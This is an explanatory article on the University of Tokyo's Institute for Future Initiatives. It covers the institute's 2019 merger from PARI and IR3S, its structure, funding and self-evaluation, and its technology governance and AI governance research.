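# The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives: founding, structure and technology governance mission

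## What the institute is and the two bodies it was made from

The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) is a policy research centre of the University of Tokyo. The university founded it on 1 April 2019 by merging two existing bodies: the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI), a small in-house think tank, and the Integrated Research System for Sustainability Science (IR3S), a research network on how human societies can last without ruining the environment they depend on. According to *About IFI*, the institute exists to make policy recommendations about the problems of future society and to do the research behind them with partners outside the university. It is also meant to help train the people who will have to deal with those problems.

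IFI's work includes climate, energy, security and innovation policy. Its best-known work on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a single research unit, which is older than IFI and moved there from PARI.

### PARI, a think tank inside a university

The Policy Alternatives Research Institute opened on 8 July 2008, directly under the Office of the President. In its first leaflet, the institute said that University of Tokyo professors had until then taken part in public policymaking as individuals, for instance by sitting on government advisory councils, and argued that the university as an institution ought to offer policymakers options. In *Message from the Former Director* (2008), its first director, Akira Morita, described an organisation of just seven members. Going by the names in the leaflet, three were academics and the rest were specialist and office staff. Five professors from other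 faculties formed a steering committee, including Makoto Gonokami of engineering, who was the university's president when the merger created IFI, and Kiichi Fujiwara of law and politics, who became IFI's first director.

With seven people, the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) could not cover a whole university's research, so it worked as a coordinator. Project members and project staff in the various faculties did the research, according to PARI's *University-wide Center*. By April 2012, PARI had 14 research units and three demonstration projects, with 92 researchers in total, according to its *Message from the Director* (2012).

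Hideaki Shiroyama, a scholar of public administration who took over PARI in 2010, said in an issue of the University of Tokyo's campus bulletin, *「行動シナリオ」中間フォローアップを終えて* (2013), that Tokyo researchers with the same interests had sometimes met for the first time on an outside government council. He saw PARI's task as pulling such scattered work together into policy options. PARI would set out the choices that mattered, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and leave society to decide among them. Fujiwara, a later director, was less neutral, writing in the Policy Alternatives Research Institute's *Message from the Director* (2017) of proposals "that should be implemented for the public need". IFI inherited both ideas, which conflict somewhat, because a body that wants its own choice adopted will write rather different papers from one that only lays out the choices.

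One of PARI's demonstration projects trained members of the public to act as legal guardians for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. By 2013 about 2,000 middle-aged and older people had earned its certificate, and PARI was supporting nearly 70 guardianship groups that the project's graduates ran. Another project dealt with technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it.

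In April 2013 the university relaunched PARI as a university-wide centre. Shiroyama expected the new status to bring stability and longer research projects. Sources differ on how many research areas PARI then had. The 2013 bulletin lists five. IFI's later account gives seven but names only six: medicine and health, risk and technology governance, innovation policy, security, universities and society, and sustainable development. PARI's own page, headed *7 Key Research Areas*, mentions six in its text and lists five. Presumably PARI added areas without updating the whole page. Technology and risk governance appears in every version. On PARI's list, it included the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which later housed IFI's AI Governance Project, and units on aviation, energy and global economic risk.

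### IR3S and sustainability science

IR3S was three years older and started out much larger. The university set it up in 2005 with national government research money and put its own president in charge. Its subject, sustainability science, was new at the time. Kazuhiko Takeuchi, who later directed IR3S, described the field in the 2013 bulletin as an attempt to reconnect disciplines that had split into narrower and narrower specialities. Its researchers try to study the planet, social institutions and individual values together, and to find responses to problems such as climate change and the loss of species.

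The IR3S's *background and history* lists Kyoto, Osaka, Hokkaido and Ibaraki universities as participants in the network alongside Tokyo. Seven other institutions cooperated, including the United Nations University and Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies. Government funding for the network ran out in 2009. A separate association, the Sustainability Science Consortium, took over the network in May 2010, while Tokyo kept IR3S going with project budgets, government contracts and company donations.

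IR3S's most durable product is probably the journal *Sustainability Science*. The bulletin's chronology dates the journal to 2006, but Takeuchi dates it to 2007 in a director's message for IR3S. IR3S also hosted the first International Conference on Sustainability Science in 2009 and helped run graduate programmes in the field. In 2013 it joined the university's institutes for advanced study, where the only other member was a physics and mathematics institute. Takeuchi compared that institute to Mount Fuji, a single high summit, and IR3S to Yatsugatake, a range of several peaks.

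IR3S also supported Future Earth, a large international programme of sustainability research. The Science Council of Japan's *Vacancy*, an advertisement for a director of Future Earth's Japanese hub, puts one of the hub's two offices at IR3S. IFI continued this role after the merger, and was one of the 12 organisations behind the hub when Future Earth reorganised it in October 2021, according to Future Earth's *Launch of the New Reorganized Japan Hub Publicly Announced* (2021).

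### Why the university merged them

PARI and IR3S jointly announced their merger on 1 March 2019 in the University of Tokyo's *東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター (Institute for Future Initiatives) の設立について* (2019). Three names recur in the founding documents. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, from ending hunger to providing clean energy, which the United Nations set in 2015 to guide work towards a fairer world by 2030. The University of Tokyo's *Future Society Initiative Magazine* describes them briefly. Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's slogan for a society that uses data and digital technology to solve social problems and grow the economy. The Future Society Initiative (FSI) was the university's own programme for the SDGs, started in July 2017 under the president's direct leadership.

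Gonokami explained how these fit together in the founding brochure, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*. When the university applied to become a Designated National University, it had promised to work with every part of society. It wanted a goal that many people could share, and chose the SDGs. The FSI was the headquarters for this effort, and IFI would be one of the organisations that carried it out. The university reorganised the FSI into a "UTokyo Compass Initiative" in April 2024, according to the University of Tokyo's *UTokyo Future Society Initiative (UTokyo FSI)*, but IFI still describes itself as a core organisation of the FSI.

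Fujiwara gave other reasons in the same brochure. He wrote that people increasingly doubted that universities did anything for society. He thought some of the criticism was close to anti-intellectualism, but that universities still owed the critics an answer. He also wrote that governments were turning from international cooperation towards national interest, even though all 17 goals needed work across borders.

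The second worry was also the theme of the founding symposium on 8 March 2019, according to its programme, the University of Tokyo's *持続可能な未来をどうつくるか* (2019). Gonokami gave the keynote. The panellists were David Malone, rector of the United Nations University; Naoko Ishii, head of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects; Hiroshi Komiyama, a former president of the university who chaired the Mitsubishi Research Institute; and Shiroyama. Fujiwara opened the event for PARI and Takeuchi closed it for IR3S.

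Most of this is a case for having a centre of this kind, and the university gave less support for merging two centres into one. It argued that PARI and IR3S covered complementary fields and both had wide international networks, so together they would make a stronger hub. It did not explain what a merger would allow that cooperation would not, and the announcement has no figures for budget or staff.

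There is some independent evidence that the two bodies had already grown closer. In February 2018 PARI marked its tenth anniversary with a conference on the SDGs, a subject both bodies worked on. A few months later, PARI reported on its news page that one of its professors, Sugiyama, had shared a best paper award from *Sustainability Science*, the IR3S journal, for a paper on research questions about climate engineering.

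IFI kept more of PARI's subjects than of IR3S's. Of the seven research divisions in IFI's 2019 brochure, five match areas that PARI had worked on, one (sustainability) continues IR3S's work, and one covers joint and sponsored research. PARI's work on health and ageing did not get its own division. The brochure lists separate addresses for the former PARI and the former IR3S, so the staff did not move at first.

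### The founding mission

The university gave IFI three approaches and three activities. The English version, which the Institute for Future Initiatives published under its own name, describes the approaches roughly as follows:

- Inclusive: work on risks that are already obvious, such as resource shortages, financial crises and social inequality, and also look for hidden ones, so that the resulting picture of society has room for people whom present arrangements leave out, future generations included.
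- Fundamental: work on particular problems in health, energy and security, but also on basic questions about what it means to be human and what shape society should take.
- Innovative: find the technologies, industrial structures and visions that would lead to a better society, given that people's values conflict, and build a platform where industry, government, universities and citizens can work on them together.

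The English and Japanese texts differ on the last of these. In English, IFI will create a better society by "overcoming the tradeoffs" between competing values. The Japanese announcement uses the more modest *fumae*, "taking into account", and the Japanese side of the brochure uses both verbs, one after the other. The difference matters because a policy institute that takes trade-offs into account tells a government who loses under each option, which is close to Shiroyama's idea of PARI, while one that sets out to overcome them promises that nobody has to lose.

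The first activity is to form a vision of the future on a scale of centuries. The founders wanted researchers to learn from hundreds and even thousands of years of human, environmental and technological history, and to be ready to rebuild concepts such as "environment" and "happiness". This work would produce several scenarios of future society, and people who could sustain a discussion of what being human means in an age of AI.

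The second activity is collaborative research, which has a shorter time scale. Population change, faster technological development and a worsening environment will aggravate existing problems in medicine, energy and security, and the institute is to develop knowledge and guidelines with outside partners to address them. The third activity is training, mainly through a graduate programme tied to the FSI.

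### How it differs from a council, a think tank and a department

University of Tokyo professors used to sit as individuals on government advisory councils, where officials choose the members and usually the question. IFI can choose its own subjects and keep working on them after a ministry has lost interest, but no ministry has to respond to its recommendations.

Fujiwara called IFI the university's think tank, but distinguished it from think tanks that do only policy analysis, because its members had made their names in basic research. Unlike an independent think tank, IFI is also part of the university, and the president appoints its head under the University of Tokyo's *東京大学基本組織規則* (2004), the university's basic rules of organisation. This means that IFI's mission followed a president's programme from the start, though IFI is not the president's mouthpiece, because the same rules protect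 the academic freedom of the teaching staff.

The university's basic rules class IFI as an "interdisciplinary research facility", along with the university museum, rather than as an ordinary academic department. A graduate school at Tokyo has students, entrance examinations and degrees, and its dean must be one of its own professors, whom the president appoints after the faculty council has discussed it. The rules set no such condition for IFI's director, and a steering committee does the work of a faculty council when IFI appoints professors. The classification also gives IFI some permanence, because facilities of this class exist to carry on research across disciplines indefinitely, while the university's many joint research organisations run for a fixed period.

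### Which founding aims anyone can check

Several of IFI's aims leave records that a reader can check. These include publishing policy recommendations and scenarios of future society, running joint projects with named firms or ministries, teaching on the graduate programme, and belonging to international networks, as with the Future Earth hub. The university's announcement set no numerical targets or dates, so a reader can establish that IFI did these things but not whether it did enough of them. The aims of being a "hub" and a "platform" are even harder to assess, because almost any centre that holds conferences could claim to be one.

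Fujiwara also wanted IFI to help create the social process by which a proposal becomes policy, an aim that is harder to test and more interesting. One can compare each recommendation with later laws or guidelines, but similar wording does not prove influence, particularly where the same professors also advise the government in person. The SDGs have a 2030 deadline, but nobody could isolate one institute's share in meeting or missing them.

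The rest cannot be checked. No one can say whether IFI has included future generations in its picture of society or got the meaning of happiness right, and no one who wrote its vision, which spans centuries, will live to see it tested. The university's application to establish the centre listed separate purposes, and in a supplement to its self-evaluation, *東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター自己点検・評価（補遺）* (2025), the institute considered how far it had met them.

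## How the institute is organised, led and judged

### Who decides what

A director and three vice directors lead IFI. According to IFI's *Organization*, the institute also has a steering committee of professors from IFI and other parts of the university, and an advisory board of outside experts. The director chairs the steering committee, which formally decides on staff, research money and research units. The committee also approved the list of candidates for the advisory board in July 2019, according to IFI's minutes. It heard a report on a board meeting at its first session of April 2021, but IFI does not seem to have published any of the board's advice.

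IFI's core faculty work at the institute itself. Affiliated faculty have their main posts elsewhere in the university, and visiting faculty come from outside it. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *People* listed 40 core faculty in January 2026, with 14 in regular posts and 26 in fixed-term "project" posts. Regular faculty have much more say in running IFI than project faculty do. In February 2026, 13 of the 14 regular faculty sat on the steering committee, but none of the 26 project faculty did. The committee also included nine professors from fields such as medicine, economics and engineering.

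Much of the committee's work concerns personnel. According to IFI's minutes, the director and 16 others met for 65 minutes on 20 January 2026 and set up three panels to select new faculty, approved the results of five earlier selections, hired a researcher and renewed the terms of 16 people. They also agreed to 20 additional posts for 11 faculty members, accepted three sums of research funding and approved a policy recommendation. According to the September 2025 minutes, the committee had approved another policy recommendation, two sums of research funding and a new division for research with outside partners.

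The research units write policy recommendations, which the committee must approve. In principle, this lets professors from other faculties object. It is hard to know how closely they read the papers, because the minutes include neither the titles nor the discussion. The January meeting had 12 agenda items, so they must have done any serious reading beforehand.

### Divisions and research units

Small research units do the actual research, and IFI groups them into divisions. It began with seven divisions, including one for technology and risk governance, and cut them to four in April 2023. In IFI's 2023 brochure, the director, Kensuke Fukushi, wrote that he wanted more exchange between researchers, and divisions that would produce more and be more visible. The four are:

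- Global governance, which studies climate change, conflict and environmental damage, along with security in a broad sense that includes food and energy. IFI's list of units puts a unit on resilient societies and economies here. East Asian security, the main subject of IFI's Security Studies Unit, falls within the same field.
- Community co-creation, which works with towns, neighbourhoods and online communities on problems such as clean energy, medical care and healthy ageing. Its method is action research, in which researchers try to solve a problem together with the people who have it, and study the results.
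- Innovation governance, which looks at how policy, management and design can steer new technology. Its eight units in January 2026 included ones on aviation, health data and the assessment of emerging technology, according to IFI's page on the division.
- Joint and endowed research, in which companies, local governments and civic groups work with IFI on practical routes to a sustainable society.

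IFI also has a Center for Global Commons, which opened in August 2020 and works to protect the natural systems everyone depends on, such as a stable climate. Its director is Naoko Ishii, one of the panellists at IFI's founding symposium.

The Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which houses IFI's AI work, was in the technology and risk division and is now in the innovation governance division. IFI's 2021 brochure describes the old division as a place to study how society should make decisions about risks and benefits. The new division is also meant to promote "desirable economic growth", while taking account of ethical, legal and social issues.

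AI is only part of the unit's work. IFI's page on the unit lists seven current projects, on topics including complex risks, the energy transition, climate engineering, food safety, and risks in space and cyberspace. The unit has 23 members, but most have their main posts elsewhere, for example in the Graduate School of Public Policy, at Osaka University or at JAXA, Japan's space agency. Arisa Ema, who long led the AI project, is now at Tokyo College, another institute of the university. In drawing on researchers based elsewhere, the unit still resembles PARI, which coordinated researchers from many faculties. Shiroyama already directed the unit under PARI, according to the Policy Alternatives Research Institute's *Technology Governance Policy Research Unit*.

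In September 2025 the steering committee approved a new name for one research unit, but the minutes do not name the unit. It was probably not the technology governance unit, because IFI was still calling that the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit in December 2025 and January 2026. A unit connected with the new division seems more likely, because the committee dealt with the name change and the division as a single item. IFI has also been inconsistent about the technology governance unit's name for years. Its list of early policy recommendations credits the second, from April 2020, to the "Technology Governance Research Unit" and the seventh, from July 2020, to the "Technology Governance Policy Research Unit".

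Each unit has a set term, which the committee can extend, as it did for one unit in November 2024, according to IFI's minutes for that month. IFI's list of closed and merged units has 13 entries, including four units that ended on 31 March 2025, one of them on data governance and another on intellectual property. The SDGs Collaborative Research Unit closed in September 2025, two years after the separate SDG division ended. This is a little surprising for an institute that the university founded around the SDGs, though other units still work on subjects that the goals cover.

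### Where the money comes from

Companies and other outside bodies fund IFI through joint research, commissioned studies and donations. Some also send staff to IFI as visiting researchers. The steering committee decides whether to accept research money, but its minutes list only the number of grants or contracts, without the amounts or the donors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the minutes how much of a unit's budget comes from a company with an interest in its findings.

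Hitachi, the Japanese electronics and engineering company, is one of IFI's partners. In March 2025, IFI announced on its news page a report on an international symposium of a Hitachi fund for research on infectious diseases. Pinar Temocin, a project assistant professor at IFI, holds her post under the Hitachi-UTokyo Lab, where she studies burning hydrogen and ammonia alongside other fuels in power stations. Public grants and foundations also support individual researchers. Fukushi has received a series of grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funding agency, and one from the Sumitomo Electric group's foundation in 2011, before IFI existed.

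This kind of funding makes jobs insecure. In April 2024 the Institute for Future Initiatives (2024) advertised for a project researcher or project assistant professor in the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, on a contract that the university might renew each year, depending partly on the budget and partly on the person's work. IFI's founders had wanted it to think on a scale of centuries, but in its self-evaluation supplement the institute linked its heavy use of outside money to its high share of fixed-term faculty, and said that it might be doing too little work on medium- and long-term problems as a result.

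### Three directors

Kiichi Fujiwara led IFI from April 2019 to March 2021, followed by Hideaki Shiroyama from April 2021 to March 2023. Kensuke Fukushi became director in April 2023 and still held the post in February 2026.

Published biographies differ on Shiroyama's term. *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, a profile from RIETI, a Japanese government research institute on economic policy, lists him as IFI's deputy director from 2019 to March 2021 and does not mention that he was director. *Hideaki Shiroyama*, a profile from the Tokyo Foundation, a policy think tank, still listed him as IFI's director in May 2024.

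Most of the evidence for who led IFI, and when, comes from its own papers. Fujiwara chaired the steering committee in July 2019, and Shiroyama was chairing it by 14 April 2021, two weeks after his time as deputy ended. Shiroyama also wrote the director's message in the 2021 brochure. The *List of Project Members* in a 2022 report by ERIA, an economic research institute for South-East and East Asia, also names him as director. Fukushi wrote the message in the 2023 brochure, and his research record lists his current post as beginning in April 2023. The Tokyo Foundation's profile was therefore about a year out of date. It is an inference that both handovers took place on 1 April, but that date is the start of the Japanese academic year and fits all the other evidence.

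Shiroyama joined the University of Tokyo as a research associate in 1989 and became a professor in 2006. He was director of PARI from 2010 to 2014 and dean of the Graduate School of Public Policy from 2014 to 2016, then returned to PARI as vice director. After the merger he was Fujiwara's deputy for two years. He has also sat on government advisory councils on subjects including nuclear safety, space policy and AI, so he has first-hand experience of the arrangement that PARI set out to improve on.

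Hideaki Shiroyama remains influential at IFI but does not run it. IFI's *Hideaki Shiroyama* lists him as holding professorships in public policy, in law and politics, and at IFI. IFI's *Affiliated Faculty* still included him in March 2026. He also sits on the steering committee and is named first among the members of the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit.

Fujiwara and Shiroyama were both from law and politics, but Fukushi has a master's degree in engineering and has published mostly on water and the environment. His background is closer to IR3S's subjects than to PARI's.

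### How IFI judged itself

In March 2025 IFI published its first self-evaluation, which covered its work up to the end of July 2024. The university requires a self-evaluation from every facility of IFI's class, and its Academic Promotion Support Office then reviews it. In February 2025, when IFI had nearly finished, the university's headquarters told these facilities to report by the end of June 2026. It also said the office would assess how far each facility had met its founding purpose and whether its plans made sense. IFI rearranged its findings under those two headings in a December 2025 supplement.

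The application to establish IFI proposed it as the hub of a worldwide network that brought together the university's knowledge. IFI would contribute to a sustainable future by promoting research across disciplines and with society. IFI later rated itself well on its research with outside partners, its international network and its contribution to a vision of the future, but found that it needed to improve its interdisciplinary research, its use of the university's knowledge and its management.

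The finding on interdisciplinary research is probably the most serious. IFI saw some excellent work in its projects on innovation and communities, but concluded that much of its research continued what its professors had been doing before 2019. If most of the research is like this, the merger of PARI and IR3S has so far achieved less than the university hoped.

IFI also criticised its own links with the rest of the university. Its faculty hold concurrent posts in many other organisations, including the FSI, but IFI found that these had not always led to research, cooperation or recommendations. It concluded that it could not claim to have brought the university's knowledge together. The committee approved 20 additional posts in January 2026, but such formal links are easy to create and do not guarantee joint work.

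IFI counted 33 policy recommendations and seven "social recommendations", which it addresses to society more widely. If the count stops in July 2024, that is about six policy recommendations a year. IFI said that the number of recommendations measures how active an institute is, not how well it performs, and that some of its public work only told a Japanese audience what specialists abroad already knew. It wanted to use its recommendations to bring about change in society, but did not estimate how much the first 33 had produced.

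IFI had appointed a coordinator for each of its four divisions and set up grants for cooperation that would strengthen its international network. In evaluating its own management, it still found that its units were active but the institute as a whole achieved too little, and that the divisions had a long way to go in promoting cooperation. The evaluation period ended only 16 months after the 2023 reform, so it may be too early to judge the reform by these findings.

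IFI grouped its next steps under six headings, which match the areas it had assessed:

- For interdisciplinary research, units should choose their subjects and members with several disciplines in mind, and IFI should build up data and methods that all its researchers can use.
- For research with partners, it needs project managers and more dialogue led by its senior management, without neglecting basic research.
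- To draw on the whole university, it would choose some topics for recommendations from the top, together with other faculties, and organise projects around global problems.
- For its international network, it would recruit leading researchers from abroad and form alliances with other institutions.
- To have more effect on society, it would open an "accelerator office" that encourages others to act on its work.
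- For its management, it would create units whose purpose is to connect people inside and outside IFI, and look for new sources of money.

The accelerator office would move IFI closer to Fujiwara's aim of getting proposals adopted, and further from Shiroyama's idea of setting out options for society to choose from. Having leaders choose topics would also be a change for an institute where the units have done most of the work. IFI's faculty discussed all six areas at a retreat on 26 July 2025, including possible partners and whom their recommendations should address. The supplement has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets for any of the six areas. In January 2026 the steering committee discussed reforming the faculty meeting, which may be a first step on management.

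IFI is assessing its own work here, so its favourable findings deserve more caution than its criticisms. It has little reason to invent the complaint that its professors are carrying on with their old research. But the criticisms may also serve its interests, since several of them support requests for new staff and funds.

IFI appears to have no published review by anyone outside the university. The Academic Promotion Support Office is independent of IFI but belongs to the same university, and the advisory board's views are not public. The University of Tokyo's list of evaluation reports, which is meant to include outside reviews, also has none for PARI from 2016 onwards, only four annual reports and a 2018 self-evaluation.

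## What technology governance means here and how AI became a main subject

### Shiroyama's idea of governance

IFI's idea of technology governance is older than IFI and owes much to Hideaki Shiroyama. In *Governance of Science and Technology*, Shiroyama (2007) started from the point that technologies bring risks as well as benefits, so a society that wants to use them needs ways of managing how people develop and apply them. He called this governance. Governments take part at every level, but so do scientists, companies, professional bodies and citizens, and they sometimes cooperate and sometimes clash. Governments work mainly through hierarchy, but governance also includes markets, social customs and dealings between organisations that cannot give each other orders.

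Technology governance requires estimating a technology's risks, usually by multiplying the probability of harm by its size, and deciding how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. Shiroyama pointed out that people accept cars, which are dangerous by any numerical measure, but resist nuclear power and genetically modified food, which experts rate as low-risk. He thought this was partly because people believe companies get most of the benefit from nuclear power and modified food. Reducing one risk can also increase another. For example, a lighter car burns less fuel but protects its passengers less well in a crash.

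Some objections do not fit into this kind of calculation. If animals have rights as important as human rights, no medical benefit can justify experimenting on them. Shiroyama described such values as a "trump card", which a society has to consider alongside the risks and benefits.

He did not think everyone involved had to want the same thing, and used a Japanese expression about people who share a bed but dream different dreams. For example, some people may support nuclear power because it emits no carbon dioxide, and others because it reduces oil imports. This view of politics is realistic, though such coalitions may not last. A long fall in oil prices might ease the worry about imports and leave the other supporters without allies.

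Shiroyama also noted that the participants have unequal knowledge. A company may keep quiet about a risk to protect its investment, and outsiders cannot easily discover it, at least in the short term. Developers may exaggerate the benefits when they want research money, and opponents may exaggerate the risks. Independent experts can help, but not with everything. In *Various Roles of Experts and Their Limits in Policy Process*, Shiroyama (2024) examined Japanese bodies for food safety, nuclear regulation and Covid-19, and found that experts had played several political roles, all with limits.

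Technology governance here includes both regulation and "soft law", meaning guidelines, principles and voluntary standards that courts do not enforce. The Institute for Future Initiatives describes the unit's task as finding a balance between too little regulation, which may increase risks, and too much, which may hold back research.

Technology assessment is also narrower than governance. Shiroyama (2012), in *Issues of Energy Technology Governance*, described it as a support for decisions. An assessment may recommend a ban, but somebody else has to impose it. *Technology assessment and TA-like activities in Japan*, by Shiroyama and Matsuo, reports that Japan once tried to make technology assessment a permanent institution, following American experience, but never succeeded. Other organisations do similar work, and AI is one of their recent subjects.

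Research ethics mostly concerns how scientists should conduct research, but a technology can raise many problems after the research is over. In a 2023 working paper for the Institute for Future Initiatives, Shiroyama discussed the Asilomar conference of 1975, where about 140 biologists, lawyers, doctors, journalists and officials agreed on how to contain experiments that recombined DNA. Critics complained that the participants took a narrow view of the risks, came mostly from the United States and included no social scientists. Rules for laboratory safety also did not settle whether farmers should grow modified crops. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States regulated the products as it did other food, while the European Union (EU) regulated everything made by genetic modification as a separate category.

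### Aircraft certification as an example

IFI's third policy recommendation, *Proposal for Aviation Safety Certification System and Technical Standardization*, shows how governance works in a field other than AI. It came from the Next-Generation Sky System Research Unit, which works on aviation, rather than from Shiroyama's unit. The paper is dated 18 February 2020, and IFI published it that June.

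Before a new model of airliner can carry passengers, the country that builds it has to approve the design, a process called type certification. Government officials often know less about the newest technology than the engineers who developed it. In the 1940s, the American authorities began to let approved individuals carry out some of the checks because the work was falling behind. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, approved companies, which can include the aircraft's own manufacturer, do much of this work, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants the final certificate.

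In 2013, a battery accident on the Boeing 787 raised doubts about these methods and led the Tokyo researchers to study them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Aviation officials from several countries reviewed the case and called for Boeing to have a certification team independent of the people who design and develop its aircraft.

The aviation unit made three recommendations for Japan, which was trying to certify its first passenger aircraft in half a century:

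- The government should set up a permanent advisory committee that includes private experts, with temporary committees for particular subjects, as in the United States.
- Public bodies and companies should agree on technical standards for new technology. American and European standards organisations already bring together manufacturers, airlines, airports, regulators and academics for this purpose.
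- Countries should work together on a more reliable and open way of certifying aircraft. Possible methods include independent teams inside companies, cooperation with foreign authorities and certification by a third party.

This is close to what Shiroyama means by governance. The state keeps its power to refuse a certificate, but relies on others' knowledge to use it well. The FAA had gone further in 2017. It rewrote its rules for small aircraft to specify the performance required rather than how to achieve it, and adopted guidelines from a private standards body.

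One difficulty with the proposal is that it calls for more help from industry soon after two crashes exposed the dangers of relying on a manufacturer. Independent checks are a sensible answer if enough independent people understand the technology, but the unit admitted that sometimes only a few people do, and said that this case needed more study. Governments that want to inspect advanced AI systems have much the same problem.

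### The grant project on AI and biotechnology

Shiroyama applied these ideas to newer technologies in a research project that began in April 2018. The project, *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, had a budget of ¥34.06 million and six co-investigators, including Arisa Ema, according to KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants. The grant was due to end in March 2022, but the researchers held a last workshop and published their main conclusions in 2023.

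The researchers wanted to know whether governments could still manage risk in the traditional way. AI and gene editing were developing quickly, private companies were doing much of the research, and cheaper tools let ordinary citizens join in. The risks had also spread beyond health and safety, for example to people's ability to make their own decisions. The researchers first studied how the technologies were changing, then classified the risks and considered how to govern them with private organisations. They paid particular attention to information sharing and soft law.

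One group studied AI, another studied biotechnology, and a third drew general conclusions with help from specialists in nuclear, space and cyber risks, who could say whether a problem was really new. The AI group compared countries and industries, held workshops on ethical design and developed the Risk Chain Model. The biotechnology group found that researchers who came from traditional genetic modification thought very differently about safety and ethics from those who came from synthetic biology, which designs new biological systems. The project's four closing papers, including one by Ema on AI governance, appeared as Institute for Future Initiatives working papers.

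Shiroyama's closing paper identified five problems that AI and biotechnology share:

- Technology develops faster than the rules for it.
- People apply the same technology in more and more fields. AI is spreading through medicine, transport, finance and defence at the same time.
- Public concern has widened from safety to human rights, fairness, security and the environment.
- Governments and companies have agreed on general principles and now have to put them into practice.
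- Technologies combine. AI can speed up biological research, which may help people who develop medicines and also people who develop weapons.

To address the first problem, Shiroyama proposed looking for possible developments early and continuing to adjust the rules. He acknowledged the limits of this approach, citing a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can still control a technology at an early stage, but by the time they know what it will do, it may be too late to change much. In a closing paper on biotechnology for the Institute for Future Initiatives, Makiko Matsuo also argued for forward-looking governance and a body to coordinate it across the whole field.

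Soft law suits this approach because organisations can write and revise it quickly, but it is hard to enforce and may lack legitimacy or be difficult to predict. Shiroyama observed that most countries use a mixture of soft and binding law. Binding laws tend to apply to one field at a time, such as food or transport, while soft law often covers a technology across all fields. He thought this division had helped to avoid conflicts between the two. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when he wrote, differed in that it would impose binding rules on AI in many fields at once. He suspected that general-purpose technologies like AI would make such broad rules more important.

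He discussed incident reports, audits and training as ways to put principles into practice. Each has unsolved problems. If the law forces companies to report accidents, they may stop volunteering information about near misses, but a purely voluntary system may not work either. People disagree about whether to model AI audits on financial audits or on product testing, and about whether a company should audit itself.

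Most of these conclusions are sensible, but Shiroyama reached them by comparing policies and institutions. He did not measure whether any set of principles had made an AI system safer. KAKEN lists 154 results from the project, including 76 presentations and 50 articles, of which only nine were peer-reviewed.

### How AI moved up the agenda

Ema had worked on AI and society for several years before she joined PARI. She studies how science and society affect each other, and wrote her doctoral thesis on public attitudes to surveillance technology. She was at Kyoto University in 2014 when, according to her World Economic Forum profile, she co-founded the Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility study group (AIR) to look at new questions about AI and society. She later served on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which published ethical guidelines in 2017,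 and on a Cabinet Office advisory board on AI.

Ema joined PARI in April 2018, the month Shiroyama's grant began, according to her website, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*. They also taught together that year on a course about technology and society. According to the course's *2018 Scuedule* (2018), Ema told the students that people from different fields would discuss what kind of society they wanted, and how technology and people could achieve it.

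The Institute for Future Initiatives traces its AI events back to two that PARI held in 2018. The May event, "Appropriate distance between humans and machines", covered robots, AI and the enhancement of human abilities. The July event covered privacy, trade and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. AI was still a small subject at PARI. None of the PARI policy proposals that the institute lists from February 2018 to March 2019 is about AI. They cover aviation, finance, electricity in Myanmar, university partnerships and national emergencies.

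People who were already working on AI brought that work to the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI). The university did not found IFI for this purpose, and the institute's English founding text mentions AI only once, in a reference to future discussions about humanity and society in a "post-capitalist age of artificial intelligence".

After the merger, the AI Governance Project expanded quickly. It held events on Chinese AI principles, on security and on police use of AI, several of them with French and German partners. The Toyota Foundation gave the project a grant to build a platform for discussing AI ethics and governance. The grant appears to have come from the foundation's 2018 programme, based on its number, D18-ST-0008.

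The project eventually had five study groups, which the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* lists. They dealt with:

- the risks of AI services;
- AI in medicine;
- visions of a future society with AI;
- "cybernetic avatars", which let people act at a distance through robots or digital figures;
- the governance of memory and forgetting.

Its partners included Deloitte Tohmatsu, the electronics company NEC, Osaka University and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that tries to connect AI theory with practice. Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services ran the group on AI services as joint research with the University of Tokyo. The group used the Risk Chain Model to study real cases. Working with companies gave the researchers practical problems to study. It also let a risk consultancy help develop methods it might later sell to clients, so it would be useful to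 know how the partners divided the costs and decisions.

The medical group brought doctors, developers and policymakers together for seminars. IFI organised the group with Keio University's AI medical centre and the editorial staff of M3, a medical information company. The Toyota Foundation grant also supported this group, as did two public research grants.

By September 2022, AI had become one of the main themes of the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI). In a job notice for a joint programme with the Toyota Foundation, IFI named three flagship projects: visions of the future in an AI society, local communities that share resources and support their members, and security and peacebuilding. It had one post to fill and said it particularly hoped for applicants who would study how technologies such as AI affect policy, international relations and security.

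### How central AI is to IFI

IFI's publications give some support to the view that AI is central. At least four of the 33 policy recommendations counted in its self-evaluation, or about one in eight, are about AI. The second and seventh came out in 2020, and the 21st and 23rd are *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* and *AI の責任ある展開に向けて*, both from 2023. A recommendation on AI audits from October 2023 would make it five. This is a large share for one project, especially as PARI had published no AI proposals in its last year, but most of IFI's recommendations were about other subjects.

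The Institute for Future Initiatives' page for the project lists two events for 2018, five for 2019, six for 2020, three each for 2021 and 2022, and two each for 2023 and 2024. Five of the seven events listed from 2022 onwards concerned GPAI's work on the future of employment, and Ema belonged to the GPAI working group on that subject. The page omits several other events that the project held in 2023 and 2024, so the decline after 2020 may mostly mean that IFI stopped updating it.

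The rest of IFI's work is stronger evidence against the claim. None of its four divisions specialises in AI, and two of the three flagship projects were about local communities and security. IFI also has research units on health data, energy and aviation. Around the start of 2025, IFI's *News* advertised two professorships at its environmental centre, the Center for Global Commons. IFI's December 2025 self-evaluation supplement lists the centre among its successes and does not mention AI.

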